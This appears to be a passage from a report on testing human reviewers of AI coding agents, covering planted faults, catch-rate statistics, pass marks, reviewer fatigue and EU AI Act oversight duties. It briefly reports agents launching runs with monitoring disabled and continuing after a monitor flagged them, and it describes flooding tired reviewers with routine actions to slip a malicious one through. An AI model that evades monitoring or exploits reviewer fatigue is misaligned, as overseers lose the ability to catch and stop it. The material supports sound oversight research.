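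Repair time is worth recording because a fault can continue after someone notices it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an incident at OpenAI in which an AI monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

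The background signals should never be used to decide whether somebody passes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests watching for reviewers who spend less time on each request while approving just as many, or who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Both are sensible reasons to look closer, but reviewers also get faster with practice. Self-ratings are even weaker evidence, because most of the programmers who missed silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were confident in their work.

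### Thirty planted faults

Suppose each reviewer handles 200 permission prompts a day and the team plants one fault per 400 prompts. Each reviewer then gets one planted fault every two working days, or about ten a month. The team plants faults only among requests worth checking under the rule given earlier, so nobody loses points for skipping harmless file reads.

After three months, one reviewer has caught 24 of 30, or 80%. For a sample this small, the Wilson method gives a better 95% interval than the simple margin of error. With p the observed share, n the number of faults and z = 1.96, the limits are

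(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

If a reviewer catches 24 of 30 faults, the confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 63% to 90%. The reviewer may therefore be missing anywhere from one fault in ten to more than one in three.

The team has faced 360 faults. If it caught 288 of them, also 80%, the margin of error is about four points, or about five if developers differ from one another as much as the airport security officers did. The team's true rate is therefore probably between 75% and 85%. A manager can use this figure to decide whether the current review process is good enough, and to track changes. With 120 faults a month, a drop of about ten points from one month to the next is more than chance would usually produce. For a single reviewer with ten faults a month, the drop would have to be about 35 points.

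Ranking the twelve reviewers would be a mistake. Even if all of them truly catch 80% of faults, there is a 53% chance that at least one will score 20 out of 30 or lower through bad luck. Measuring the airport officers with a reliability of 0.8 took 214 trials on average. The formula for test length puts the reliability with 30 faults at only about 0.36. Collecting 214 faults at ten a month would take 21 months, and the supplier will probably have replaced the agent several times by then.

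If a reviewer's score is very low, however, the team should help them without waiting another year. A reviewer who catches five of 30 faults, for example, has an interval from 7% to 34%. For everyone else, the useful part of an individual result is the list of missed faults, which the reviewer can go through with a colleague.

### Setting the pass mark

A pass mark should come from the harm that misses cause. Suppose N requests of one kind arrive each month, a share p of them are faulty, and each fault that gets through costs L. If the team can accept a monthly loss of T, the share of faults it misses can be at most

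T / (N × p × L).

In the invented figures for the web shop, a reviewer sees 200 database changes a month. Six of them (3%) are faulty, and each takes 40 hours to fix, so missing all six would lead to 240 hours of repairs. If the team can accept 24 hours of repairs a month per reviewer, reviewers may miss 10% of the faulty changes, and the pass mark is 90%. Faulty software installations are more common, at eight a month, but each takes only ten hours to fix. With the same 24-hour limit, reviewers may miss 30% of them, so the pass mark is 70%.

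But in that example, a proper check revealed only 80% of faulty database changes and half of faulty installations, so nobody could reach either pass mark, however diligent. The team would have to make the faults easier to see, for instance by running each database script on a copy first and showing which records it changed. It could also add a second reviewer. Two people who each miss 20% of faults would together miss 4% if their misses were independent, but both will often miss a well-hidden fault.

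The team can tell whether a catch rate meets the pass mark only if the interval around that rate lies entirely above or below the mark. If half of the 360 planted faults were database changes and reviewers caught 144 of those 180, the team's rate is 80% with a margin of about seven points, which is clearly below the 90% pass mark. One reviewer who caught 12 of 15 also has a rate of 80%, but the interval runs from 55% to 93%, so the team can't tell whether that reviewer meets the pass mark.

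The pass mark also has to account for false alarms. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, studies software that decides which of an agent's actions to refer to a person, and gives a catastrophic miss 50 times the weight of a false alarm. Suppose ten of every 1,000 requests are faulty. One reviewer catches nine but also refuses 10% of sound requests, for a total penalty of 50 + 99 = 149. Another catches only seven but refuses just 1% of sound requests, for a total of 150 + 10 = 160. The totals are close, although the catch rates are 90% and 70%. If a miss has only 20 times the weight of a false alarm, the totals are 119 and 70, and the second reviewer is much better. The ratio of 50 is Turan's choice, so a team has to set its own.

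### How testing changes what it measures

Reviewers who see the same planted faults repeatedly will learn to recognise them. A rising catch rate is then weak evidence that they are catching more of the faults the agent makes itself, and the same doubt applies to the airport officers' improvement. The team can base new faults on recent incidents, retire each one after use and compare catch rates on new and old types. It can also give a colleague a mixture of planted and real faults and ask which were planted. If the colleague does much better than chance, reviewers can probably tell them apart too.

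Timing can also give the test away. If a fault arrives exactly every two days, anyone who has just caught one can relax for two days. Giving every eligible request the same small chance of carrying a fault prevents this. With one fault expected per 400 requests, about 37% of 400-request stretches will contain none and 26% will contain two or more, so catching one doesn't help anyone predict when the next will come.

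Even random timing cannot remove the effect of knowing about the programme. Pistillo and colleagues note that tests with planted faults probably overstate detection in real work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. To measure the effect, a team could announce a month without planted faults and compare how many of the necessary checks people make then with how many they make in other months.

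False alarms may increase because a reviewer who is praised for catches and faces no penalty for refusals will refuse more. The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure for one person than the catch rate. A reviewer sees about 4,000 requests a month, so a rate of 1% has a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. Someone has to check that the roughly 40 refused requests were sound, which takes an afternoon.

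A fault that reasonable people would approve also damages trust in the test. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one called 45 of 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. These reviewers were simulated, but a team would do well to ask a few colleagues whether a proposed fault is one before counting anyone's failure to stop it.

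Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. It would help to agree beforehand that managers see team results and that individual results go only to the reviewer concerned, unless the score is very low. If a company breaks this agreement, reviewers may stop reporting their own near misses, and the company would lose more information than the scores provide.

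Mitchell and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If a bonus depends on the catch rate, whoever writes the faults will be under pressure to make them easy to catch. The review of later defects provides a check on this. If the team catches more planted faults but no fewer serious defects escape review, it has probably become better at the test without improving its oversight.

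### Fewer and better-chosen requests

The right response to a bad result depends on which step failed. If the logs show that reviewers never opened the evidence, they may be getting too many requests. If they opened it but missed the fault, they need clearer evidence or more knowledge. If they caught the fault but failed the takeover test, sending them fewer requests will not help.

The argument for asking for approval less often is that reviewers' attention runs out. Turan simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of which needed a person's approval or should never have run. A language model scored the risk of each action, and the software referred those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 referrals. After that, each referral lowered the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reached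 20%.

When the software referred every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. At the best threshold, it referred 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. If the reviewer could handle 50 referrals before tiring, the figures were 39% and 22%. An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's tiredness. Sending 50 routine actions before a malicious one succeeded 40% of the time when the software referred 88% of routine actions, but never when it referred 26%.

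This result comes from a simulation, and Turan acknowledges that it follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The assumed rate of tiring does not come from data on people, and dangerous actions are far rarer in most real work than in the simulation. The improvement also depends on leaving out the right requests. In this model, dropping requests at random would let more dangerous actions through, because unreviewed actions are never stopped and even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five.

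The best human evidence shows that reducing the number of prompts is not enough to improve oversight. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote standing rules faced 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for people who approved every action, but they blocked less of the agent's overreach. The 95% interval for the difference was 8 to 32 percentage points. Automatic permissions explain little of this difference, since participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. The groups' systems differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show that fewer prompts made people less careful, but it provides no evidence that fewer prompts make people more careful.

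The content of the prompts probably matters as much as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions ran without separate approval, often because users had switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. These are reports of failures, so they can't show how often such prompts work well. Hossain and colleagues provide more direct evidence that better prompts help, since their participants caught more unsafe requests when the prompt showed the consequences. Salerno and colleagues suggest stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to undo.

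An agent could also learn when to ask. *Hedwig* describes one that asks less often about types of action a developer has usually approved. In a test with 11 file changes, it asked about all four that a language-model judge had marked as ones a cautious developer should see, while Claude Code with written instructions asked about two. But the developers' past decisions were synthetic, and the system treats an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wants fewer check-ins. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of prompts, which is above that threshold, and a tired reviewer who approves everything would teach such an agent to stop asking. A team that uses one should count only verified approvals as evidence.

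### Rotation, practice and software

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. They recommend a break, a change of task or retraining when an overseer misses planted faults. Breaks and rotation do not depend on tired people noticing their own fatigue, which is an advantage. However, this is a position paper, and it tests none of these measures.

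The evidence for rotation is indirect. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and in the airport data, detection fell after ten minutes of heavy work. Neither finding shows that changing tasks restores performance, or how long a break has to be. A team that already plants faults could test this by having reviewers change tasks after every 50 prompts in some randomly chosen weeks and not in others. Three months of this, with 180 faults under each arrangement, would give the team a good chance of detecting a rise of about 12 percentage points in the catch rate.

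Practice without the AI is the natural response to a failed takeover test. Bainbridge's argument about skill supports it, and the fall in adenoma detection among Polish doctors after they began using AI is a reason to take the risk of losing skill seriously. But no study discussed here showed that regular practice restores a skill people lost through using AI. Practice takes relatively little effort and seems worth trying, as long as the team does not expect it to improve the catch rate on permission prompts, since a developer who is excellent at repairing databases can still approve the fortieth script of the day without reading it.

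The remaining option is to have software do the checking. A program can make checks that need no judgement every time, such as whether a backup exists or a file is off limits. For requests that need judgement, Anthropic replaced most prompts with a classifier that blocked far more dangerous commands than its testers did, although Yan found no clear difference between human and automated review. Pistillo and colleagues also note that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, and that OpenAI's agents have launched runs with monitoring disabled.

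Moving the check also changes what the team has to measure. Pistillo and colleagues cite figures for Anthropic, where monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50, after software has filtered and summarised them. They propose planting flaws anywhere in the agents' activity and measuring the share that both the monitors and the people miss. Suppose the monitors cover 95% of activity and flag 90% of the flaws in it, the filter passes on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of what reaches them. The whole system then catches 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 55% of the flaws, although the reviewers' own score is 80%.

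American clinical laboratories already face tests like this, in which they must process samples whose results the regulator knows but they do not. Pistillo and colleagues found no published equivalent for the people who review what AI monitors flag. They also recommend measuring how long reviews take during a surge in flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, a team that reviews 50 a week would need 100 weeks to clear them, and would still need ten weeks if it worked ten times as fast.

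### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply a high-risk AI system in a way that enables human overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. They must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the system, known as automation bias.

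People can be aware of automation bias and still not resist it. A provider could explain the bias in a manual, and its users might still approve nearly everything. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. The requirement about stopping the system is more concrete, but it covers only whether the system lets an overseer stop it, not whether a particular overseer would do so in time.

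These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. Those amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A coding agent working on a web shop probably falls into neither group, so its supervisors would follow a schedule like the one above by choice.

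Article 14 doesn't specify a test, score or pass mark. Harmonised standards could add that detail, and systems that conform to them are presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. By October 2026, only one had been published for the Act, and it covered quality management. A European draft on human oversight, listed by Germany's standards body DIN as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias" and others on reaction time and overload. Its table of contents lists no particular test, and the draft, which was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, may still change. Separate international guidance, DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was also still a draft when its consultation ended in February 2026.

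*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a given setting. The choice of test will matter a great deal in practice, because a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course on automation bias, but the reviewer who caught five of 30 planted faults could still pass it.
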